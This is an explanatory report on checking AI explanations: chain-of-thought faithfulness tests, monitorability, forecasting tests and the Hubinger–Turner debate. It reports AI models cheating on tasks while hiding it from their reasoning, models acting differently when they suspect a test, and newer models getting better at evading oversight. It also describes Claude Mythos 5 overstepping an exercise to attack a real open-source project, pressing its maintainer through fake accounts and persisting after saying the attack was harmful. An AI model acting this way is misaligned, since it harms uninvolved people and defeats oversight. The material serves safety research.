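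More training doesn't necessarily help. On Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training went on. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that on three families of open models, unsupported details increased even as the texts became more useful for predicting behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that long training can make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks.

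The agent that got no reliable help from an SAE did better with an NLA, and could find the root cause without seeing any of the model's training data. That NLA began as a copy of the investigated model, so its weights already held what the model had learned about the biases. Its text may have come from that knowledge rather than from the activations. This weakens any claim that the text shows what the model was computing at a given moment, though it hardly matters to an auditor if the answer is right.

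If a describer reports that M suspects a test, the engineer should first show the same prompt to a model that sees only the text. If that model also answers "this looks like a test", the describer has added nothing beyond what the text shows. For a stricter check, the engineer could make a describer from a copy of M and then teach only M an invented fact, such as that every payment to a certain fictional supplier is a test. A describer that reads M's activations should then report a suspected test when that supplier's name comes up, even though the text alone gives no reason to suspect one.

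## Tests of whether a model's own explanations are true

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so a developer can get an explanation in plain English without training a second model to describe activations. Before acting on a payment request, the bank's model M might write, "This is a large transfer to a new supplier, so I should ask the customer to confirm it." If chains of thought are true, reading them is the easiest way to learn why M behaves as it does.

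Chains of thought are worth taking seriously because models sometimes need them to solve a problem. Every word a model writes becomes part of its input for the next word, so it can use the chain to store intermediate steps. If a problem needs more steps than the model can carry out in one pass through its layers, it has to write some of them down. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring chains of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) also recommends this monitoring, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and that changes in how developers build models could make it stop working.

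A plausible chain of thought may still be false. Training rewards chains that lead to good answers, and a chain can do that without describing how the model reached the answer. M may ask for confirmation because the request looks like a test, but write about the size of the transfer because a careful banker would. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it tested for cheating on tasks tried to cheat. The models often didn't mention cheating in their chains of thought and didn't reliably admit it when asked.

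Self-report faithfulness is how closely a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer. It is different from circuit faithfulness. Researchers can't look up the real reasons directly, so they change something and check whether the answer and the explanation change as they should.

### Hints

In the most common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and count how often its chain of thought acknowledges the hint:

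$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer that acknowledge the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

Researchers at Anthropic published the best-known version of this test in 2025 as *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their hints included a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and an answer that the model had supposedly obtained by unethical means. Young (2026) reports in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* that the researchers found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, acknowledged hints 39% of the time.

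These invented cases show how the scoring works:

| Case | Answer without hint | Hinted answer | Answer with hint | What the chain of thought says about the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | C | "The professor says C, so I'll go with C" |
| 2 | B | D | D | Nothing |
| 3 | A | B | A | Nothing |
| 4 | C | A | A | "The professor says A, but I'll work it out myself" |
| 5 | D | B | B | Nothing |
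| 6 | B | C | A | Nothing |

Only cases 1, 2, 4 and 5 count, because the model didn't switch to the hinted answer in the other two. Case 1 acknowledges the hint, and cases 2 and 5 don't. Case 4 mentions the hint but denies using it. The score is therefore 50% if a mention is enough, and 25% if the chain of thought has to give the hint as a reason.

Case 6 shows another problem, which is that models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason. Some switches to the hinted answer must also be chance, and a chain of thought can't be blamed for leaving out a hint that had no effect. A researcher can estimate how many there are from the switches to other answers. If $h$ answers switch to the hinted option, $m$ of those acknowledge the hint, $o$ answers switch to some other option, and each question has $k$ options, then

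$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{m}{h - o/(k-2)}$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions. When a hint is added, it switches to the hinted answer 240 times, acknowledging the hint in 60 of those cases, and switches to one of the two remaining options 80 times. If those 80 switches are due to chance, there are 40 chance switches per option. The hint therefore caused only about 200 of the 240 switches, and the acknowledgement rate rises from 25% (60 of 240) to 30% (60 of 200). This correction assumes that chance switches are spread evenly over the options and never come with an acknowledgement. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released a filter that makes such estimates less sensitive to questions on which most of the change is noise.

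Deciding what counts as an acknowledgement can matter much more than chance. Young collected 10,276 cases in which 12 open models had switched to a hinted answer, and scored them all in three ways. The first looked for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same phrases, then had a panel of three language models vote on the cases without a match. The third had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer or only came up in passing. These are some of the rates, in per cent:

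| Model | Phrases | Phrases and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4 | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1 | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| All 12 models | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by the second method and seventh by the third. Most of the disagreement is over cases like case 4. When the hint was someone's opinion, the panel method classified as faithful 883 chains that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet accepted only 2 that the panel method rejected. When the hint concerned how the answer would be graded, the two methods' overall rates were only 2.9 percentage points apart. DeepSeek-R1 scores at least 74.8% in this study, compared with 39% in Anthropic's, though the two studies used different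 prompts and versions of the model.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that rewording their judge's instructions changed all models' rates by similar amounts, which would leave comparisons between models intact. Young's three methods apply different standards, however, and the comparisons changed with the method. Results also depend on which text the researcher reads, since models acknowledge hints more often in their thinking than in the answer they show the user, according to *Lie to Me* (2026).

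M's engineer could add the words "sandbox account" to some real payment requests and look at the cases where M then starts asking for confirmation. If M's chains of thought in those cases mention only the size of the transfer, they have left out a cause. If they mention the sandbox, the engineer has learned only that M reports this one cue when the request states it explicitly. Chua and Evans point out that a model may have many other reasons that the test doesn't cover.

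### Truncated and corrupted reasoning

Other tests leave the question alone and damage the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic introduced several of these in 2023. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tried four of them on Llama 3.1 8B with multiple-choice logic questions. The last column gives the average change in the score of the model's original answer, on a scale from −1 to 1:

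| Test | What the researcher does to the chain of thought | Sign that the reasoning matters | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts it short and asks for the answer at once | The answer changes | 0.65 |
| Filler tokens | Replaces all of it with dots | The answer changes | 0.65 |
| Adding a mistake | Puts an error in one step and has the model continue from there | The answer changes | 0.40 |
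| Paraphrasing | Rewords the beginning and has the model continue from there | The answer stays the same | −0.04 |

Llama's answers depended heavily on the chain of thought but hardly at all on its exact wording. If paraphrasing had changed many answers, the model might have been using the choice of words to carry information that a reader wouldn't notice.

These tests show whether a model's behavior depends on its chain of thought, not whether the chain is true. A correct explanation may have no effect on the answer, as when someone who already knows that 7 × 8 is 56 writes out a derivation. A model can also depend on a false explanation. Suppose M suspects it is being tested, and this leads it to write "this is a large transfer". M then reads those words and asks for confirmation. Deleting them would change what M does, so the chain would pass even though it omits the suspicion that led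 M to write them.

### Removing knowledge from the weights

Tutek and colleagues (2025) change the model instead of the text. Suppose a model says that Mozart never owned a telephone, and its reasoning has two steps: Mozart died in 1791, and the telephone came later. The researchers train the model to forget the content of one step, with a constraint to keep its other predictions stable, and ask the question again without a chain of thought. If the model now says that Mozart may have owned a telephone, it was using that knowledge. They repeat this for each step:

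$$\text{FUR} = \frac{\text{steps whose removal changes the answer}}{\text{all steps}}$$

FUR stands for faithfulness through unlearning reasoning steps. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Llama 3.1 8B had an average FUR score of 0.22 on the logic questions. Some researchers count a whole chain as faithful if any step passes, instead of scoring the share of steps that pass. A chain with one passing step out of five then scores 100% rather than 20%, so a developer should say which scoring method it used.

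Unlike the tests on text, this test checks the explanation against something in the model's weights. But it works only when the model gives the same answer with and without its chain of thought, which excludes the problems where the model most needs to reason in writing. It's also slow, taking about 25 minutes per question on this fairly small model, and the retraining may damage knowledge that the researchers meant to leave alone.

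### Intervening on concepts

Wang and colleagues' own method looks at activations. They run the model on a question twice, once for a direct answer and once with its chain of thought included, and use one SAE to find the features that are active at the answer in each run. Then they ablate the features that the two runs share from the direct run, and measure how far the probability of the answer falls:

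$$\Delta p = P(y \mid a) - P(y \mid a - W_{\text{dec}}\, z_{\text{shared}})$$

Here $y$ is the model's answer, $a$ is the direct run's activations at one layer, and $z_{\text{shared}}$ is the list of feature strengths with all but the shared features set to zero. If the answer's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.25, $\Delta p$ is 0.65.

Averaged over layers, $\Delta p$ ranged from 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic problems to 0.92 for Qwen3-8B on easy science questions. A close match between the two runs' features barely predicted a high $\Delta p$, so measuring the match alone would not have been enough. Of the questions with an above-median match, 54% had an above-median $\Delta p$, compared with about 50% of all questions.

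As a control, Wang and colleagues ablated an equal number of randomly chosen features that were active only in the direct run. They describe the effect as close to zero, which is accurate for some models but understates it for others. On the easy science questions, ablating the random features lowered Llama's answer probability by 0.195, about half of the 0.371 drop from ablating the shared features. Many of the shared features might also reflect the multiple-choice format rather than the reasoning. When the researchers left out features that were shared on more than 90% of questions, an average of 87% of the effect remained, but only 30% remained for Llama on the logic questions.

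The choice of layer also affects the score. On the logic questions, Llama averaged 0.145 across layers and peaked at 0.350 at layer 25. Wang and colleagues suggest reporting either the average or the peak, so a developer that wanted a higher score would report the peak.

The bigger limitation is that the calculation ignores what the chain of thought means to a reader. A high $\Delta p$ shows that the model relies on some of the same features whether or not it reasons in writing, which it could do even while writing false reasons. When Wang and colleagues compared the features' descriptions with the text, some important shared concepts were missing from the text, and some of the text's content was missing from the most active features. They present $\Delta p$ as a measure of how much the two runs reuse the same features, and don't claim to have settled what faithfulness is.

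### Disagreement between the tests

These tests often disagree about which chains of thought are faithful, which suggests that they don't all measure the same thing. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) applied the hint test to three small models, and it classified at least 80% of their chains as unfaithful in every setting. They then ran two other tests on the chains classified as unfaithful. The filler-token test found more than 20% of these to be faithful in many settings, and up to 60% in one. For one Llama model, the unlearning test found at least half of the chains it could assess to be faithful, whatever the task or hint. A Gemma model had a larger share of faithful chains than the Llama model by the filler-token test and a smaller share by the unlearning test.

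Zaman and Srivastava argue that failing to mention a hint doesn't make an explanation unfaithful. A chain of thought compresses a huge calculation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out, and what the hint test detects may be incompleteness rather than falsehood. To test this, they sampled many chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ would acknowledge the hint:

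$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer and $c$ is the number of those that acknowledged the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma reached nearly 0.9 with 16 samples. The two Llama models stayed below 0.5, and extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata or in visual marks.

This support is weaker than it looks because a user normally reads only one chain, while a model that acknowledged the hint in just 13% of its chains would have an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16 tries. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if the extra samples only picked out lucky cases, the score should have risen for every kind of hint.

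Their second argument is causal. They gave the model the original question together with the chain it had written after seeing the hint, and compared the probability of the hinted answer with its probability under the original chain:

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x, c_{\text{hint}}) - p(x, c)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the question without the hint, $c$ and $c_{\text{hint}}$ are the chains written without and with it, and $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer. For the professor hint, the effect was clearly different from zero on all three models and all three question sets, even though the chains didn't mention the hint. So the chain helped determine the answer, rather than only justifying one the model had already settled on.

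A chain of thought that the hint has shaped might still mislead a reader about why the model chose the hinted answer, if it leads the model to that answer without mentioning the hint. Zaman and Srivastava seem right that the hint test measures whether a model reports a known influence, and that one omission doesn't make everything else in the chain false. They don't claim that every chain of thought is faithful. But the omission is what matters to a developer who wants to know whether M reacts to signs of a test. Zaman and Srivastava's results also depend on a judge whose labels often differed from their own annotations of which chains acknowledged a hint (precision 36%, recall 31%), although their findings held when they kept only chains with no words from the hint.

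The scores also correlate weakly with one another. On Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues found correlations of about 0.10 between $\Delta p$ and the tests that corrupt the text, and 0.25 between $\Delta p$ and FUR. They take this as a sign that the tests capture different aspects of faithfulness, but one of the tests could also be measuring something else entirely. Without ground truth, nobody can tell which explanation is right. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared several metrics with annotated chains. The metrics could distinguish faithful reasoning from after-the-fact reasoning when the model's answer was correct, but none did detectably better than chance when it was wrong, and most of the unfaithful chains had wrong answers. A language model acting as judge did better, but its score also fell, from 0.830 on correct answers to 0.679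 on wrong ones.

Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank raised a more basic objection in 2024, which Sun and colleagues (2026) recount in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They argued that tests that alter the text measure self-consistency. These tests compare some of a model's outputs with others without examining the process that produced them, so a model could pass by consistently giving the same false explanation.

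*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis that includes Sun and colleagues' work, reports that gains on one faithfulness metric don't always carry over to others, and recommends evaluating the metrics together. A developer that trained its model on the hint test and reported only that score would show little about whether the model's other explanations are true.

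### Predictions from an explanation

An explanation should also help its reader predict what the model will do next, and researchers can test this with people or another model as the reader. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that needs no reader. The researcher identifies the factors that were decisive according to the chain of thought, changes them in the prompt, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the chain of thought implies. If M writes that it asked for confirmation because the transfer was $50,000, it should stop asking when the amount is $50 and everything else is the same.

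M could pass this test even if its explanation is incomplete, because the size of the transfer may be only one of its reasons. The engineer also has to vary something the explanation leaves out, such as whether the conversation is a test. If size were the only reason, M would ask about large transfers equally often in tests and in real conversations. It asks 18 percentage points more often in tests, and a reader who trusted the explanation would not expect that difference. Zaman and Srivastava similarly point out that a chain of thought can be detailed enough for an observer to predict the answer and still not mention the hint.

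### Reasoning that models don't write down

The case for reading chains of thought is strongest when a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps. Models have quickly become able to solve harder problems without written steps. AISI measures this ability by giving them maths problems and not letting them write any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes.

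*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a similar figure from a broader set of tasks. It estimates that, without a chain of thought, Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly every task in the set. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

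The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to some changes in architecture and to lower perplexity (more accurate text prediction). Developers pursue lower perplexity anyway, since it generally makes models more capable. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. Its documentation for Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who did the AISI tests, also found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that newer models are better at evading oversight.

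If a model can reason its way to an answer without writing out a chain of thought, cutting the chain short won't change the answer, so the chain will fail the early-answering and filler-token tests of faithfulness even if every word of it is true. Unwritten reasoning will also let FUR and $\Delta p$ apply to more questions, because both require the model to give the same answer with and without the chain.

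Deciding whether to confirm a payment is far easier than solving a 40-minute maths problem, so M may not need to write out its reasoning to do it. The engineer can check by turning off M's chain of thought and rerunning the test prompts and real requests. If M still behaves differently on the two, the cause works without written reasoning, and a thousand chains of thought that never mention a test would be little evidence that M can't recognise one.

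## Predicting and explaining behaviour as a test of understanding

Developers who know something about a model that other people don't should be better at predicting what it will do. An examiner can check this regardless of whether the knowledge came from a probe, a circuit or ten thousand transcripts, so forecasts come close to the method-agnostic standard that Hubinger wanted. The weakness of this test is that people can often predict things they don't understand.

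### How to run a forecasting test

For a claim about training, the developer has to write the forecast down before training starts. For a claim about a finished model, it is enough to do so before anyone runs the model on the test inputs. The steps are:

1. The developer gives someone outside the team a dated copy of the explanation to be tested.
2. An examiner picks inputs that the developer hasn't seen.
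3. The developer gives a probability for each outcome, such as 0.9 that M will ask for confirmation.
4. A comparison forecaster, who has the same public information but not the claimed knowledge, does the same.
5. The examiner runs the model and scores both sets of forecasts.

A common score is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecasts and what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

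Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

Suppose the examiner uses 100 test prompts and 100 real requests, and M asks for confirmation on 98 of the test prompts and 80 of the real requests. The comparison forecaster knows only how often M asks overall, while the engineer knows that M asks more often in tests.

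| Forecaster | Forecast that M will ask | Right answers if forced to say yes or no | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 0.89 every time | 89% | 0.098 |
| Engineer | 0.98 for tests, 0.80 for real requests | 89% | 0.090 |

The engineer has found something true and important about M, but this knowledge doesn't increase the number of right answers, because both forecasters would say "yes" every time. It improves the Brier score only a little. To detect this kind of knowledge, an examiner has to choose cases on which M's behaviour varies.

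The same comparison can measure what an explanation is worth to other people:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

To test an engineer's explanation of a system M, an examiner might run M in advance, keep the results sealed, and select 200 real requests, half of which led M to ask for confirmation. Forecasters then predict whether M asked for confirmation on each request. Suppose those who have read only M's past transcripts get 62% right, and those who have also read the engineer's explanation get 71%. With 200 answers from each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gain of 9 percentage points runs from about 0 to 18 points. With 800 answers from each group, it would run from about 4 to 14.

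A third group should get an explanation that is plausible but false, since any explanation may make people think harder about the task. If that group gets 67% right, only 4 of the 9 points come from the content of the engineer's explanation.

### What people do with explanations

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured how much several explanation methods improved people's predictions of small classifiers' outputs. Participants studied examples of a classifier's inputs and outputs, predicted its output on new inputs, then studied examples with explanations and predicted again. They saw no explanations for the new inputs, because an explanation can give the answer away. In another version of the test, participants saw an input, its output and an explanation, then predicted the output after a change to the input.

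Few of the explanations clearly helped. One method, which lists the parts of the input that most influenced the output, improved predictions on tabular data. Another, which compares the input with a similar example, helped people predict the effects of changes to the input. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help. This is what research on the feeling of understanding would suggest.

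People who can predict a model's output may still not notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with help from a simple model. People who could see the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But seeing the workings made people worse at spotting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

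Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader. The explanations they tested from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often led to wrong predictions, and the more plausible explanations were no more reliable.

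Even experts can trust interpretability tools too much. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use two popular tools on data with common faults, and surveyed another 197. The data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Some took the existence of a chart as a reason to believe the model was sound.

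A similar mistake occurred in 2026 with a newer tool, the chain of thought. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, and said the models seemed to believe the targets were simulated. In September, after a fuller investigation, Anthropic conceded that it had been too quick to infer the models' beliefs from their own statements. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards concluding that the targets were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real.

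### Where developers forecast well and badly

Developers are best at forecasting loss, which usually falls along a smooth curve as training compute $C$ increases:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

where $b$ is negative and $c$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Developers fit $a$, $b$ and $c$ to small models and extend the curve. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any partial results.

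OpenAI used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its error in predicting text. The forecast was impressive, but it required almost no knowledge of how GPT-4 works and left open what the model would be able to do. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success on some programming problems quite well, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

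Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that predicting a model's capabilities before training it was "like a fun guessing game". Barnett and Thiergart quote this remark in *Declare and Justify* (2024) and argue that nobody had the track record needed to rely on such forecasts. A forecaster would have to track changes in data and algorithms as well as compute, and know which lesser abilities always appear before a dangerous one. They add that there may be too few generations of models before the dangerous ones to build a track record.

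Forecasts of particular abilities can still be badly wrong. For example, the forecast that models would pass 7 minutes of unwritten reasoning by 2028 was too slow by more than a year.

Narrow training produced a more worrying surprise. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of these questions were misaligned, including some that recommended that AIs enslave humans.

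Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. These ratings are not probabilities, so they cannot be used to compute a Brier score, but this is still a rare case of experts recording their expectations before they knew the results.

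In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was just as insecure, but the model didn't become broadly misaligned. The misalignment therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, and a developer who checked only what skill the data taught would not have predicted it.

### Hubinger's objections and Turner's proposal

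Hubinger finds forecasts attractive because what people most want to know is whether a model will turn on its developers when it gets the chance, and answering that requires a forecast. But in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, he doubts that people who can predict a model's behaviour in cases they can test can also predict it in that case. He gives the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. A model could in principle misbehave only when its input contains the factors, and a tester who doesn't know them can't write that input.

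He also points out that people can forecast well without understanding. Someone who wanted to predict a language model could study ordinary web text, since that is what the model learned to imitate. Or M's engineer could train a similar model and use its answers as forecasts. These may be excellent, but they wouldn't explain how either model works.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, proposed a much stricter forecasting test in 2023. Developers would have to predict a model's probabilities for the next word on hundreds of prompts supplied by the government, without running the model. Given "In the year 2042, humans finally", they might predict 4% for "unlocked" and 1.5% for "achieved". If their average error exceeded a fixed tolerance, they could not deploy the model. They could use other AIs only if they could predict those AIs' outputs to the same standard. This condition is meant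 to rule out Hubinger's similar model.

Turner thought that even a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters would probably fail the test for now. The test would therefore have stopped developers from training new frontier models for a long time, which Turner considered a benefit.

When Hubinger repeated his objections, Turner replied that statistics about web text could reduce a forecaster's error only to a certain point. To reduce it further, the forecaster would have to learn something about the model's internal workings. Hubinger answered with a thought experiment about a superintelligent model that imitates web text only because doing so serves a hidden goal. The best way to predict such a model would be to become very good at predicting web text. Those predictions would succeed on every prompt a tester could write, but fail as soon as the model detected a good opportunity to act on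 its goal.

Turner agreed that passing the test would not be enough to call a model safe, and recast the test as one evaluation among several. He still expected it to reveal a lot about the models developers were likely to build, though he conceded that 200 prompts might not narrow down the possible mechanisms much. In 2024 he withdrew his endorsement of the proposal because he no longer believed in the danger of deceptively aligned models.

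Other commenters found ways to cheat. A developer could train a model to give simple, predictable answers unless the prompt begins with a secret password, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests. Or a developer could train the model to follow a table of common word pairs just closely enough that the table passes the test, even though the developer understands only the table and not the model.

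The most useful idea from the exchange is probably Turner's suggestion that developers predict the effects of editing the activations. Web text contains no information about what M will do when an examiner ablates twelve of its attention heads. An engineer who has found the right circuit can predict that the gap between tests and real requests will almost disappear, while someone who has only read transcripts has to guess. A twin would also help less, because its heads may function differently from M's. Hubinger's thought experiment still applies, since the examiner can only run the edited model on prompts that somebody has thought of.

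### Removing the data behind a fault

Hubinger proposes that developers fix faults only by removing training data. This directly tests whether a developer knows what training did, which a forecast about the finished model does not. The developer names the documents it thinks caused the fault, then retrains the model from the same starting point without them. For comparison, it should also retrain the model with the same number of randomly chosen documents removed instead. If the developer is right, the fault disappears only when the named documents are removed, and the model's other abilities survive in both cases.

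The amount of data the developer removes matters. Deleting every Russian document would presumably have stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from answering English prompts in Russian, but it would have required no insight, unlike finding the faulty examples. A developer who is partly right can also fail the test. If two sets of documents are each enough to teach the behaviour, removing only one will not change it, just as ablating one of two identical circuits changes nothing.

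Retraining a frontier model to settle one question costs too much, and Hubinger had no good approximation. A commenter suggested methods that erase a concept from a finished model. Those would show that the developer can find the concept in the weights, but not that the developer knows which training documents put it there. Repeating only the last stage of training is cheaper and still tests whether the developer knows which data caused a fault, as long as the fault arose at that stage. The emergent misalignment experiments are close to this, since the researchers varied a small fine-tuning dataset and kept all earlier training the same.

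Hubinger was unsure whether the test was either necessary or sufficient, but thought it would give real evidence. The test would work equally well on harmless behaviour, so an examiner needn't wait for something to go wrong.

### Explaining a failure after it happens

An examiner can ask developers to explain failures that have already happened. Hubinger thought that requiring them to say exactly why every past failure occurred might be enough to prevent catastrophic ones. Two inquiries published in October 2026 show how far developers and outside investigators are from being able to do this.

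In July, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

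According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a news report on Anthropic's findings, the exercise's instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route, and Mythos 5 tried permitted methods before it turned to the outside project. That mistake explains why the model got stuck, but not why it attacked a stranger.

To investigate that, both organisations restarted the run from chosen points, with simulated tools and no internet access, and changed what the model could read. This is similar to activation patching, but it changes text instead of activations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on when a task is too long for its memory. AISI added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real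 person with no part in the exercise.

| Inquiry | Where the replay starts | Change to the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before the attack | None | Attack begins in 83% of replays |
| Anthropic | Before the attack | Model's earlier reasoning notes possible harm to real people | Attack begins in 13% |
| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | None | Model stops in 2% |
| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | Text shows that the developers are real | Model stops in 5% |
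| AISI | Just before it submits the code | 16 clarifications | Attack continues in 25 of 25 |
| AISI | Just before it submits the code | The same, plus a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | Attack continues in 3 of 25 |

The Anthropic figures come from Bot Mutiny. AISI counted preparations for an attack as continuing it. The two inquiries edited different things, but their results are consistent. A reminder of possible harm had a large effect before the attack began and very little once it was under way. This is a causal finding about this run that nobody could have reached by reading the transcript alone.

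The replays also showed that asking the model is a poor way to predict what it will do. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it kept attacking. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, although the gap was clear in only three when the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real.

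It is less certain why Mythos 5 persisted. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the maintainer, such as treating a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model they tested. All 15 kinds favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Anthropic's hypothesis, quoted in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026), is a kind of "momentum", in which the model's notes and past actions imply that someone has approved its current course.

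Both accounts fit the table, and both could be true. Replays might distinguish them if the notes kept all the same facts about the maintainer but left out every trace of the earlier attack steps. If momentum is the main cause, the model should then stop much more often. If an investigator recorded that prediction before running the replays, the results could show that an explanation made in hindsight was wrong.

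The inquiries established even less about the mechanism and how it arose in training. AISI suspects that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. Järviniemi and colleagues call their evidence for this relatively indirect, because they had no information about how Anthropic trained the model. They also relied heavily on chains of thought and on the model's answers to questions, and acknowledge it is unclear how to verify either.

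Anthropic does have that information, and had already searched it for the cause of similar reasoning in the incidents it reported in July. It found no single root cause. Some training transcripts contained biased reasoning, but this didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't directly rewarding it. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the bias on a separate test. By Hubinger's standard this is the weaker kind of evidence, because it shows that Anthropic can reduce the fault by adding data, not that it knows which data caused it. Studies of the model's activations weakly suggested that its statements about being in a simulation sometimes expressed more confidence than its internal state reflected.

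No one at Anthropic had predicted the problem either. The company's audits before release had found no sign of misalignment this severe, and they had never included a hacking exercise that seemed real in some ways and artificial in others and had no permitted solution.

Newer models behave better, but the reason is unclear. When AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios like the original, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether Anthropic fixed the fault or the newer models recognised the test. The two explanations lead to opposite forecasts of how a model would behave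 if it believed the exercise was real.

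## Proofs and estimates computed from a network's weights

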